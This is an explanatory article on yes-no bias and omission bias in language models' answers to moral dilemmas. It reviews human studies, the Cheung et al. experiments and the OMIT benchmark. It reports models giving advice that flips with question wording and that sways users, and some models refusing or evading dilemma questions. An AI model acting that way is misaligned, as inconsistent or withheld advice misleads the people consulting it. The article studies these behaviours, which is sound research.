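# Question polarity and yes-no bias in language model moral decisions

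## What a yes-or-no moral question measures

Question polarity is whether a yes-or-no question asks about doing something or about doing the opposite. "Should you report him?" and "Should you refrain from reporting him?" have opposite polarity but concern the same decision, so anyone with a settled view has to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give the same answer to both. They show a yes-no bias, which is a tendency to favour one of the two words regardless of what it means for the decision. The first studies of moral questions found a bias towards "no". This matters to people who ask chatbots for advice and to researchers who use such questions to measure a model's moral leanings.

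In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put the same dilemmas to language models and to people. 404 Media's article on the study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. According to the article, a language model answers "no" to both.

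The two answers conflict, because the first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it. A user who asks only once doesn't see the conflict, and the advice they get depends on how they happened to word the question.

This assumes that the two questions are real opposites, and some pairs are less strictly opposed than they seem. A person can neither approve of nor oppose a friend's choice, or can think that neither quitting a job nor keeping it would be wrong. Two "no" answers are consistent in those cases. Questions about what to do leave much less room for this, since you will either be on the call or not. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asks models whether they approve of a course of action and, separately, whether they oppose it. Huang treats the two questions as intended complements, so "yes" to one should mirror "no" to the other. On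 that reading, a respondent who is evenly torn would answer each question at random, which produces no average lean toward "yes" or "no". Real neutrality could still account for some of the double "no" answers to questions of this kind.

### The default and the question

The meaning of "no" depends on the default as well as the question's polarity. The default is what will happen if the person deciding does nothing. During the call, the default is that nobody helps the roommate. 404 Media also describes the reverse situation, in which the meeting has not started, you are already sitting with your roommate, who is asking for help, and the question is whether you still go. Here the default is that you keep helping. A version of a dilemma with a fixed default is called a frame, and you can ask a question of either polarity in each frame.

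| Default | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help unless you act | About acting: "Do you leave the call to help?" | You act, and your roommate gets help | You do nothing, and your roommate gets no help |
| No help unless you act | About refraining: "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" | You do nothing, and your roommate gets no help | You act, and your roommate gets help |
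| Help continues unless you act | About acting: "Do you leave your roommate for the meeting?" | You act, and the help stops | You do nothing, and the help continues |
| Help continues unless you act | About refraining: "Do you stay with your roommate rather than go?" | You do nothing, and the help continues | You act, and the help stops |

Someone who cares only about the roommate answers the questions in this table, from top to bottom, yes, no, no, yes. Someone who prefers to do nothing, regardless of the consequences, answers no, yes, no, yes. A third respondent always answers "no," whatever the question. The last two give the same answers to the questions about acting, so a researcher who asks only those questions cannot tell them apart.

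Some tests ask only questions in which "yes" means acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 dilemmas, each framed in two ways. In one dilemma, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first frame, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have it done. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether you will stop it. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first frame and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count "no" in both frames as omission bias, a preference for inaction. Using two frames rules out the explanation that the model is following a view about euthanising deer. It doesn't rule out a preference for the word "no", which would produce the same answers because both questions ask about acting.

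A change in a question's polarity is easy to confuse with a change in which option is the default. 404 Media illustrates the preference for inaction with a job that you hate but that helps many people, and contrasts "do you quit?" with "do you stay?" Doing nothing means keeping the job in both versions, so the questions differ only in whether "yes" means quitting or staying.

A single answer also reflects the layout of the prompt. Huang points out that one token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, gives the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of the chosen option all at once. If the prompt ends with "answer yes or no", "no" is also the option listed last.

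### Omission bias in people

The term "omission bias" covers both a preference for inaction and the related tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction. Psychologists had documented the preference for inaction in people long before anyone gave moral dilemmas to chatbots, so it is a natural first explanation for a run of "no" answers.

Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe a vaccination study they published in 1990. They told people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They then asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate. A parent who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people gave a figure well below 9, with an average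 of about 5 among this group, and some would accept no risk. The reluctance shrank sharply when the researchers added that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of the flu. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such results show either an "omission" or a "bias".

Paired scenarios give cleaner evidence. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John, who could have warned him, keeps quiet. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. Silence was rated less immoral than the recommendation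 by 37 students (65%) and more immoral by one. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and an innocent driver takes the blame. For this story, 39 students (68%) rated silence as less bad and nobody rated it worse.

The students usually justified rating the act as worse by saying that John did more to cause the stomach ache when he spoke. They may also have read a stronger intention into the act, so Spranca and colleagues ran a version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 35 people who agreed that the intentions were equal in at least one of the stories, 12 still rated the act as worse, and none rated the omission as worse. That is a smaller share than before, but the new version differed in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the drop to any one of them.

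A further experiment examined people's own decisions rather than their judgments of John. People rated a treatment with a 15% chance of causing brain damage against an infection with a 20% chance of causing it. They preferred the more dangerous inaction in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). With the risks swapped, they preferred the more dangerous treatment in 3 of 144 (2%). Most people preferred the lower risk most of the time, but preferences for the higher risk more often favored inaction.

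The basic finding has held up reasonably well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the 1991 result in a preregistered experiment with 313 people. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average of g = 0.45, meaning that ratings of acts and omissions differ by a little under half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.14 to 0.77), and some of their tests pointed to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so a study that asks a model what to do and compares the answer with human omission bias is using the type of question where the human effect is weaker.

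A preference for inaction also differs from a preference for the status quo, although the two usually go together. Baron and Ritov describe experiments from 1992 in which people had to act to keep the status quo, and they favoured giving it up. Schweitzer found some preference for the status quo even when no option was an omission, so both preferences may exist. In the table above, the default is only the result of doing nothing.

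### When a preference for inaction is defensible

Spranca and colleagues use "bias" for a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their own goals, including altruistic ones. They apply the word here because they see no morally relevant difference between the act and the omission in their stories. Many philosophers would dispute at least the general version of that claim. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) describe the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

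Philippa Foot held that rights against interference are, in general, stronger than rights to aid, so it takes more to justify killing someone than to justify failing to save them. Warren Quinn added that if others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his body is not really his, because he never has the final say over what is done to it. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn towards five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander should be indifferent, but Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone.

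On the other side, James Rachels saw no moral difference between Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who means to do so but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on how many of the ways a person could have moved would have led to the same result, and it is hard to see why that number should matter morally.

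Even Foot's view does not amount to "when in doubt, do nothing", because a person can do harm by failing to act, as an actor does who spoils a performance by not turning up. A person can also allow harm through an action. In Bennett's example, a benefactor lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment. Philosophers disagree about whether the actor really does harm and the benefactor only allows it.

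Kamm's trolley case is useful for interpreting a model's answers. Someone who agrees with Kamm says "no" to turning the trolley, whichever group it is heading for. The "no" lets different people die in each case, but the two answers are consistent because the default has changed. If asked instead whether to leave the trolley on its course, the same person has to say "yes". Saying "no" to both turning the trolley and leaving it would be a contradiction that no theory of doing and allowing could resolve, because the tracks, the people and the default are the same in both questions.

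### The human habit of agreeing

Human survey respondents tend to have the opposite bias, called acquiescence, which is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. In the studies Krosnick reviewed that tested both a statement and its opposite, an average of 52% of people agreed with the statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Courtesy probably explains some of this difference. Fatigue may also contribute, if people look first for reasons to agree and stop before they consider reasons to disagree.

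Since language models learn from human writing, Braun expected them to pick up the human tendency to agree. In English, they leaned towards "no" instead. A tendency to disagree doesn't fully explain this, because most of the models Braun tested also leaned towards "no" on questions like "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means accepting the clause as valid.

### How a chat model comes to say "yes" or "no"

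Developers first train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that this objective leads models to reproduce the patterns of word use that recur most often. The resulting base model continues text, so when given a dilemma, it may answer or carry on with a second dilemma. Developers then turn the base model into a chat model through further training. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with suitable replies, so that it answers. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate replies, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Refusal training, which overlaps with both of these, teaches it to decline harmful requests.

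When a prompt requires a one-word answer, the chat model computes a probability for every possible next token, including "yes" and "no", and the software either picks the most likely token or samples one according to those probabilities. Some models write out their reasoning first, which changes the probabilities for the answer. Either way, the dilemma is only one influence on the answer. If training has made "no" a more likely reply to questions in general, "no" will also be more likely in reply to the dilemma.

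Scoring has to separate refusals from "no" answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o1-mini responded to the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing others. Across 1,000 requests for advice on whether to push, the model answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4%, evaded the question in 7.4% of cases and declined outright in 33.1%. Counting the outright refusals as "no" would raise the "no" share to 52.5%, turning a lean towards pushing into a majority against it.

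## Models and people answering the same dilemmas

The best-known evidence that chat models say "no" more often than people do comes from three studies that gave the same dilemmas to both, with 1,250 human participants in total. Cheung and colleagues published the studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025, along with a fourth study of whether fine-tuning is the cause.

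The human answers also help check the questions. If a model answers "no" to both versions of a question, the versions might not be real opposites, or doing nothing might be the better choice in the story. Either problem should affect people as well as models, so a tendency to answer "no" that appears only in models is harder to attribute to the questions.

### Study 1: a preference for inaction

Study 1 compared 285 people from a representative US sample with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. Each person and each model received 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In a collective action problem, a person's interest conflicts with the good of the group, as when someone decides whether to save water during a drought.

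The moral dilemmas set cost-benefit reasoning, which allows breaking a moral rule for a greater good, against following the rule. They come from a collection that Körner and Deutsch built around historical events. Huang reuses the dilemmas and lists them under names such as Robin Hood, Lifeboat, Tax and Tyrannicide. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* also adapts 13 dilemmas from the collection, and gives as examples resigning from a laboratory that experiments on animals, paying for stolen financial records so that tax evaders can be convicted, and making physician-assisted suicide legal.

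In the trolley problem, saving more people means both acting and breaking the rule against killing, so someone who refuses may be respecting the rule or may just prefer not to act. To separate these explanations, Körner and Deutsch included stories in which the rule favours acting and cost-benefit reasoning opposes it. According to Dolan, the models endorsed inaction more than people did whether or not the action broke a rule. Strict rule-following can't explain that, because it would have led the models to endorse acting whenever the rule called for it.

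People were often divided, so the models were not departing from a right answer that was obvious to nearly everyone else. In the human choice rates that Huang takes from the study, about 20% of people chose the cost-benefit option in Robin Hood, 44% in Operations and 71% in Rope Ladder.

Cheung and colleagues asked the models for advice on the dilemma in some prompts and to emulate a research participant in others. Dolan reports that the biases appeared under both kinds of prompt. Some researchers have proposed using models in place of participants, but a model that chooses inaction much more often than real participants do is a poor substitute, even if inaction is wise. A model giving advice need not agree with the average American, so disagreement is a less serious fault than advice that changes with the wording of the question.

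In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the participants, more often endorsing options such as donating money or helping a competitor. The researchers warned against taking this as evidence of deep moral reasoning, since fine-tuning a model to be helpful and harmless could produce the same answers.

According to 404 Media, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing. That average implies that each of the four models chose it at least 97% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

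A questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of question would give these models an altruism score of about 75%, compared with 50% for people. The models would look more generous, although they were no more willing than people to help when helping required action. But a preference for inaction cannot fully explain the Study 1 results, because donating money is an action.

### One dilemma in four versions

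Assisted suicide, a topic in Study 1, illustrates how researchers separate the two biases. Suppose a legislator has to decide whether it should be legal. It is currently illegal in one frame and legal in the other, and the question can ask about changing the law or keeping it. The table shows invented results for a model that answers each of the four versions 100 times.

| Law now | Question | "Yes" answers | Answers in favour of legality |
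|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | "Do you legalise it?" | 30 | 30 |
| Illegal | "Do you keep the ban?" | 40 | 60 |
| Legal | "Do you ban it?" | 10 | 90 |
| Legal | "Do you keep it legal?" | 70 | 70 |

The yes-no bias is the difference in support for legality between questions where "no" favours it and questions where "yes" does. The model supports legality 75% of the time on average when "no" favours it ("Do you keep the ban?" and "Do you ban it?") and 50% when "yes" does, a bias of 25 percentage points towards "no".

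Testing for omission bias requires comparing answers under different defaults. The model supports legality 80% of the time when it is already the law and 45% of the time when the legislator would have to change the law, a 35-point gap in favor of inaction. Lee and colleagues adopted their two-frame test from Cheung and colleagues.

Both gaps are net figures. Shifts towards "yes" cancel shifts towards "no", so a gap of zero does not prove that every answer was consistent.

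### Study 2: rewording the questions

The researchers preregistered Study 2, which had 474 new participants. They rewrote the dilemmas to test whether people and models gave consistent answers to logically equivalent versions. The models again favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards "no", so their advice depended on which version they received. Dolan describes the human answers as relatively stable.

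Cheung and colleagues changed a question's polarity by rewording the whole question, as in the roommate example. This avoids clumsy negatives, which could confuse people and models. But rewording can also draw attention to something different. "Stay in the meeting rather than help" makes the neglect of the roommate explicit, which could itself encourage a "no". Huang, who usually swaps only the word "approve" for "oppose", concedes that neither method produces a perfect logical opposite.

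Cheung and colleagues also seem to have reworded the question in only some of their stories, possibly a small number, so a few unusual pairs could noticeably affect the average. When Huang built question pairs for 20 items based on these dilemmas, the original materials supplied both questions for only seven. Huang wrote the missing question in the same style for each of the other 13.

The claim about "no" also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of the 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, says that the models tended to answer "no", "except GPT-4o". The published abstract says that "most" models did so and does not name the exception. In both versions, the preference for inaction was more uniform across models than the lean towards "no". The preprint had two studies, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and reported 490 people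 in Study 2, while the journal version reports 474. The journal version also added the everyday dilemmas of Study 3 and the fine-tuning comparison.

### Study 3: everyday dilemmas from Reddit

People rarely ask chatbots whether to assassinate a tyrant. For Study 3, which they also preregistered, Cheung and colleagues adapted more everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. 404 Media lists "pregnant", "family dog" and "roommate" among the categories. Dolan mentions a dilemma in which a person chooses between spending time with a partner and with friends.

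The models showed both biases again. The 491 human participants' answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question. The yes-no gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 points, about twice the human gap, to 33.7 points, about seven times the human gap. All four models showed question effects, including GPT-4o, which had not shown them in the preprint.

404 Media explains the pairs with the forum's own question, asked as "Am I the asshole for doing X?" and "Am I the asshole if I don't do X?" Taken literally, both can consistently be answered "no", because a person may be blameless either way. The human answers weaken this explanation of the models' answers, because people can also think that nobody is to blame, so the human gap should have been large as well.

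### Whether the models amplify a human bias

The word "amplified" fits the preference for inaction in Studies 1 and 2, where people had the bias and models had more of it. It fits less well on the questions about helping others, where people were about equally altruistic whether or not they had to act. The models' share of altruistic answers rose from about half to 99.25% between those two conditions, a bias that people did not show on those questions.

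Cheung and colleagues describe the lean towards "no" as something that has not been found in people. Studies usually find that people favour "yes". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, start from the observation that people tend to do this regardless of the truth. They suggest that people may feel social pressure to agree with the person asking, or may imitate the answers they usually hear. Krosnick's figures for agreement with opposite statements also differ by about ten points, more than twice the gap in Study 3. Wording can therefore affect people's answers, and the low human figure may partly reflect these particular dilemmas.

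Averaging over people can also hide inconsistency, because opposite habits cancel out. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 always answer "no", 25 always answer "yes" and 45 answer consistently. More than half contradict themselves, yet the group's average gap is only 5 points, close to the human result in Study 3. Repeated answers from one model are more like repeated interviews with a single person, so they don't average out differences between individuals. A model's gap could therefore exceed the human average without exceeding the gap of a typical inconsistent person.

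Whether this objection matters depends on the intended use. An average does not show how inconsistency varies from person to person, which matters when judging whether a model is less consistent than an individual. But the average is a reasonable comparison when millions of users consult the same few models. Friends who give advice make mistakes in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a population, whereas a single model's lean towards "no" does not because every user gets advice with the same lean.

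Sampling a model more times on a short list of stories gives a more precise estimate of how it answers those stories, but shows little about how it would answer others. Lee and colleagues criticise the study for using only 13 paired vignettes and few model families, and for taking its scenarios from earlier research on people without a reproducible procedure for choosing them.

The layout of the answers could also affect the comparison. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier claims about how closely models agree with people. They found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" substantially altered the models' answers, and concluded that the earlier claims did not hold up. They were examining other research, but the same caution applies here, because a model's result with one layout may not carry over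 to another.

These objections mostly concern how much more biased the models are than people. The finding that they are more biased remains reasonably well supported, especially for the most affected model. Human answers near 50% have room to move in either direction, so closeness to 0% or 100% cannot explain the small human gap on those questions. The most affected model's gap of 33.7 points is also large, whatever the right human comparison is. The evidence is weaker for the model with a gap of 9.8 points, which is only 5.2 points above the human average.

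### Newer models and new respondents

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Studies published after June 2025 have tended to update either the models or the human data, but not both.

Lee and colleagues test eight models and no human participants. Huang tests ten newer models and finds that the direction and source of the bias vary among them. Huang takes human choice rates from the original study and uses them as context, not to compare models with people.

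*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, from January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies, with the same wording, options and rating scales, and compared their answers with those people had given in the earlier studies. When a model refused because it had no personal moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up telling it to choose. That makes the data more complete, but some of the "model judgments" are answers the model gave only after this follow-up.

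*A moral Turing test*, also from 2026, collected new answers from 30 people but compared them with answers from two old versions of GPT-3.5. It mainly examined whether 153 other participants could tell the human and machine answers apart, and whether they agreed with them.

None of these four studies tests both current models and new human respondents on the same pairs of opposite questions. The comparison in Study 3 is therefore still useful as a human baseline, but it would be a mistake to apply its range of 9.8 to 33.7 points to the chatbots people use now.

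### Whether inconsistent advice sways people

The harm from biased advice depends on how users respond to it, which Cheung and colleagues did not test. Maier told Dolan that the effect on people's judgment is still an open question. Maier also mentioned research in which people rated a model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and more correct than an expert ethicist's, which is a reason to expect some influence.

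*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provides more direct evidence. On 14 December 2022, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several versions of the same question, each in a new conversation. One version asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Another asked what the right thing to do would be if the choice were between letting five people die and sacrificing someone else. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers did not establish whether the wording or chance variation between answers caused the reversals, so the results are evidence of inconsistent advice but not specifically of yes-no bias.

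A week later, the researchers showed these answers, three for sacrificing one person to save five and three against, to people in an online experiment. Each participant read one answer and then judged a trolley dilemma. In the switch version, you can divert the trolley from five people to one. In the bridge version, you can stop it by pushing a large stranger onto the track. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

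The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, most people accepted the sacrifice after reading an argument for it, and most rejected it after reading an argument against it. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. In the bridge dilemma, the advice may have had a somewhat weaker effect when participants knew it came from ChatGPT, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

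People also underestimated the advice's influence. Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they believed they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgment without the advice.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people for the experiment but analysed only the 767 (41%) who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice afterwards. They had preregistered this rule, and it makes sense to study people who understood what they read. Still, people who remember the advice may be the ones who took it most seriously, so the effect on everyone who sees such an answer could be smaller. The results show that opposite advice leads to different judgments, but because all 24 conditions included advice, they don't show how far either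 answer moved people from what they would have thought on their own.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with two studies totaling 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions, including some that weren't moral, about as much as expert advice did. But decisions that rested on negative emotions were particularly hard to shift, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who worry more about making a wrong decision were more open to both kinds of advice, while trust in AI did not predict who would be influenced. If that result generalizes, telling users to trust chatbots less may not protect the people most likely to follow them.

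AI advice can also improve decisions. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US four scenarios designed to trigger common biases, such as continuing with a plan because of money already spent. One group had no AI help, a second could click for advice, a third saw it automatically, and a fourth saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI reduced some biases, and its effect depended on its design and on the bias. The scenarios were not moral dilemmas, but the result is a reason not to assume that a biased adviser always leaves people worse off than no adviser.

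These experiments suggest that chatbot advice can change people's decisions, but none compared what users did after seeing a model's answers to two opposite wordings of a question. The effect of a lean towards "no" would partly depend on how people phrase their questions. If they ask about doing and refraining equally often, the lean would push some users towards acting and others away from it. If they mostly ask about the step they are considering, as in "should I quit?", it would discourage action overall.

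## How a lean towards "no" is counted as a preference for inaction

When every question asks whether to act, a model that favours the word "no" will seem to favour inaction.

In an evenly balanced dilemma, a respondent with no bias would choose inaction half the time. Let *o* be the amount a bias towards inaction adds to the probability of choosing inaction, and *n* the amount a bias towards "no" adds to the probability of answering "no". When "no" means inaction, both biases raise the probability of choosing inaction, so it is 0.5 + *o* + *n*. When "yes" means inaction, the bias towards "no" lowers that probability, so it is 0.5 + *o* − *n*.

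Suppose *o*, the true pull towards inaction, is 0.10 and *n*, the pull towards "no", is 0.20. The model then chooses inaction with a probability of 0.80 when asked "Do you leave the call to help?" and 0.40 when asked "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" The average of the two probabilities is 0.60, which is above an even split by 0.10, the value of *o*. Half the difference between them is 0.20, the value of *n*.

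A researcher who asked only the first question would find an excess of 0.30 and report a preference for inaction three times as strong as the real one. One who asked only the second would find 0.40 and conclude that the model prefers to act.

Here, *n* covers anything that makes "no" more likely regardless of what it means in the question. The cause could be the word itself, its position as the last option, or a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes.

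The arithmetic also assumes that the pulls add up, which can't be true near the ends of the scale. If *o* and *n* were both 0.30, the chance of inaction would be 1.10. Statisticians often avoid this by adding effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of its opposite. Simple addition is still adequate for moderate biases. For answers of 0.80 and 0.40, it puts the chance of inaction without the pull towards "no" at 0.60, compared with 0.62 using log-odds. But it is poor for a model that almost always gives the same answer, since for answers of 0.99 and 0.60 it gives 0.80, compared with 0.92 using log-odds.

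### What each set of questions can separate

Most dilemmas aren't evenly balanced, so the model's answers also depend on its view of the outcomes. If it favours one, it will choose inaction more often when that outcome is the default and less often when it isn't. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on which questions they ask.

| Questions asked | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|
| One question about acting, one default | Only *o*, *n* and the stance mixed together |
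| Both polarities, one default | *n* alone, but *o* mixed with the stance |
| Questions about acting, both defaults | The stance alone, but only the sum of *o* and *n* |
| Questions in which "yes" always favours the same outcome, both defaults | *o* alone, but *n* mixed with the stance |
| Both polarities, both defaults | *o*, *n* and the stance separately |

In the example of the invented legislator deciding on assisted suicide, the answers to all four versions had a 35-point gap between defaults and a 25-point gap between question forms. Each gap is twice the corresponding pull, so *o* is 0.175 and *n* is 0.125. A researcher who asked only "Do you legalise it?" and "Do you ban it?" would find that the model chose inaction 80% of the time on average, but could not tell that the excess of 0.30 over an even split came from both pulls.

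Asking all four versions also tests the assumption that the pulls add up. With these values, adding the pulls predicts each of the legislator's four results to within 2.5 percentage points. A much larger error would suggest that the pulls interact, for example because the model is more likely to say "no" when a question proposes something drastic.

### How the OMIT benchmark works

OMIT, the benchmark with the injured deer, asks only about acting, under both defaults.

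Lee and colleagues started with 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. They first had to identify which of the two options in each dilemma amounted to doing nothing. They used a word-matching rule to do this for 343 dilemmas and a language model for another 318. They dropped the remaining 19, in which neither option was clearly inaction.

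OpenAI's GPT-5 then rewrote each dilemma as a pair with the same people and the same two possible outcomes, but opposite defaults. In one pair, you owe money to a relative who is now rich while you are struggling. In the first version, you have not started to repay the debt, and the question is whether you will. In the second, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow, and the question is whether you will cancel it. A "no" leaves the debt unpaid in the first version and paid in the second. Lee and colleagues discarded four malformed pairs, which left 657.

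To find the contested cases, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every pair in the roles of a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a pair only if at least one persona favoured one outcome under both defaults and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome under both. They dropped 256 pairs on which all five personas gave the same pattern of answers and another 183 on which no two personas were opposed in this way, which left 218. The test itself doesn't use the personas. A model answers each version in a separate call and has to reply "yes" or "no".

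A model that answers "no" to one version and "yes" to the other favours the same outcome in both. Lee and colleagues count "yes" to both as action bias, the opposite of omission bias.

The table gives their rates for the eight models in the main test. The last column can be calculated from the others, because a pair of "no" answers adds two to the count of "no" answers, a consistent pair adds one and a pair of "yes" answers adds none.

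| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Consistent | Share of all answers that are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 0.58 |
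| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 0.42 |

These rates are for dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected as hard. The average omission bias rate was 0.30 on those dilemmas and about 0.17 on a random sample from all 657 pairs.

### Why the score cannot separate the two pulls

Using both defaults cancels the model's stance on the outcome. But "no" always means inaction in OMIT, so *o* and *n* raise the share of "no" answers in the same way, and that share minus 0.5 equals *o* + *n*.

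For Gemma-3-12B, the sum is 0.27. A model with a bias of 0.27 towards inaction and none towards the word "no" would get this result, and so would a model with a bias of 0.27 towards "no" and none towards inaction. A researcher could tell them apart by reversing the questions about the deer so that "yes" means inaction. If your friend is waiting for your word, the question would be whether you will have them hold off. If your friend is about to proceed, it would be whether you will let them. The first model would mostly answer "yes" to these questions, and the second would mostly answer "no". OMIT has no questions of this type.

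The omission bias rate also needs a baseline, since chance alone produces some double "no" answers. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would say "no" to both versions a quarter of the time. If *o* is 0.10, there is no pull towards "no", and the two answers are independent, an evenly balanced dilemma would produce a double "no" 36% of the time. Adding an *n* of 0.20 raises this to 64%, even though the preference for inaction is unchanged.

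Models answering at random should say "no" to both versions about as often as they say "yes" to both. Most of the eight models say "no" to both far more often, so chance can't be the main explanation for their answers. Gemini-2.0-flash has the lowest omission bias rate of the eight but says "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues take this as a warning that a model with a low omission bias rate can still be inconsistent. They call the pattern an action bias, although a lean towards the word "yes" would produce the same answers.

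Of the five additional models Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.179), DeepSeek Chat (0.220) and GLM-4.6 (0.252) all said "no" to both versions far more often than "yes" to both. Grok 4.3 said "no" to both 11.9% of the time and "yes" to both 14.7% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 6.0% and 8.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias "remains observable" in the additional models, but the results for Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o show some inconsistency and no overall lean towards inaction.

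In their preprint, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was the only model with no lean towards "no", although it did prefer inaction. If *n* accounted for much of the OMIT score, a model without it should score low, and GPT-4o does. This is only suggestive, because the dilemmas differ, Cheung and colleagues did find question effects in GPT-4o in the later journal version, and a weak preference for inaction can also produce a low score.

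Lee and colleagues guarded against one other reason for saying "no". They told GPT-5 never to make a boss, commander or other superior responsible for the default, because a model might decline to interfere out of deference. But they still allowed defaults set by hospital committees and court procedures, whose decisions also carry some authority. Even your own scheduled bank transfer is a sign that you had reasons to repay the debt. A "no" in the second version could partly reflect respect for an existing decision, which can be sensible and is different from a preference for doing nothing.

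They end by suggesting that omission bias is "not merely a surface-level artifact of prompt wording", but a test in which "no" always means inaction can't establish that.

### Advice about existing policies

A study of climate advice by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo could provide better evidence of a real preference for leaving things as they are. The university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models asked whether to proceed with a plan answered "yes" 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

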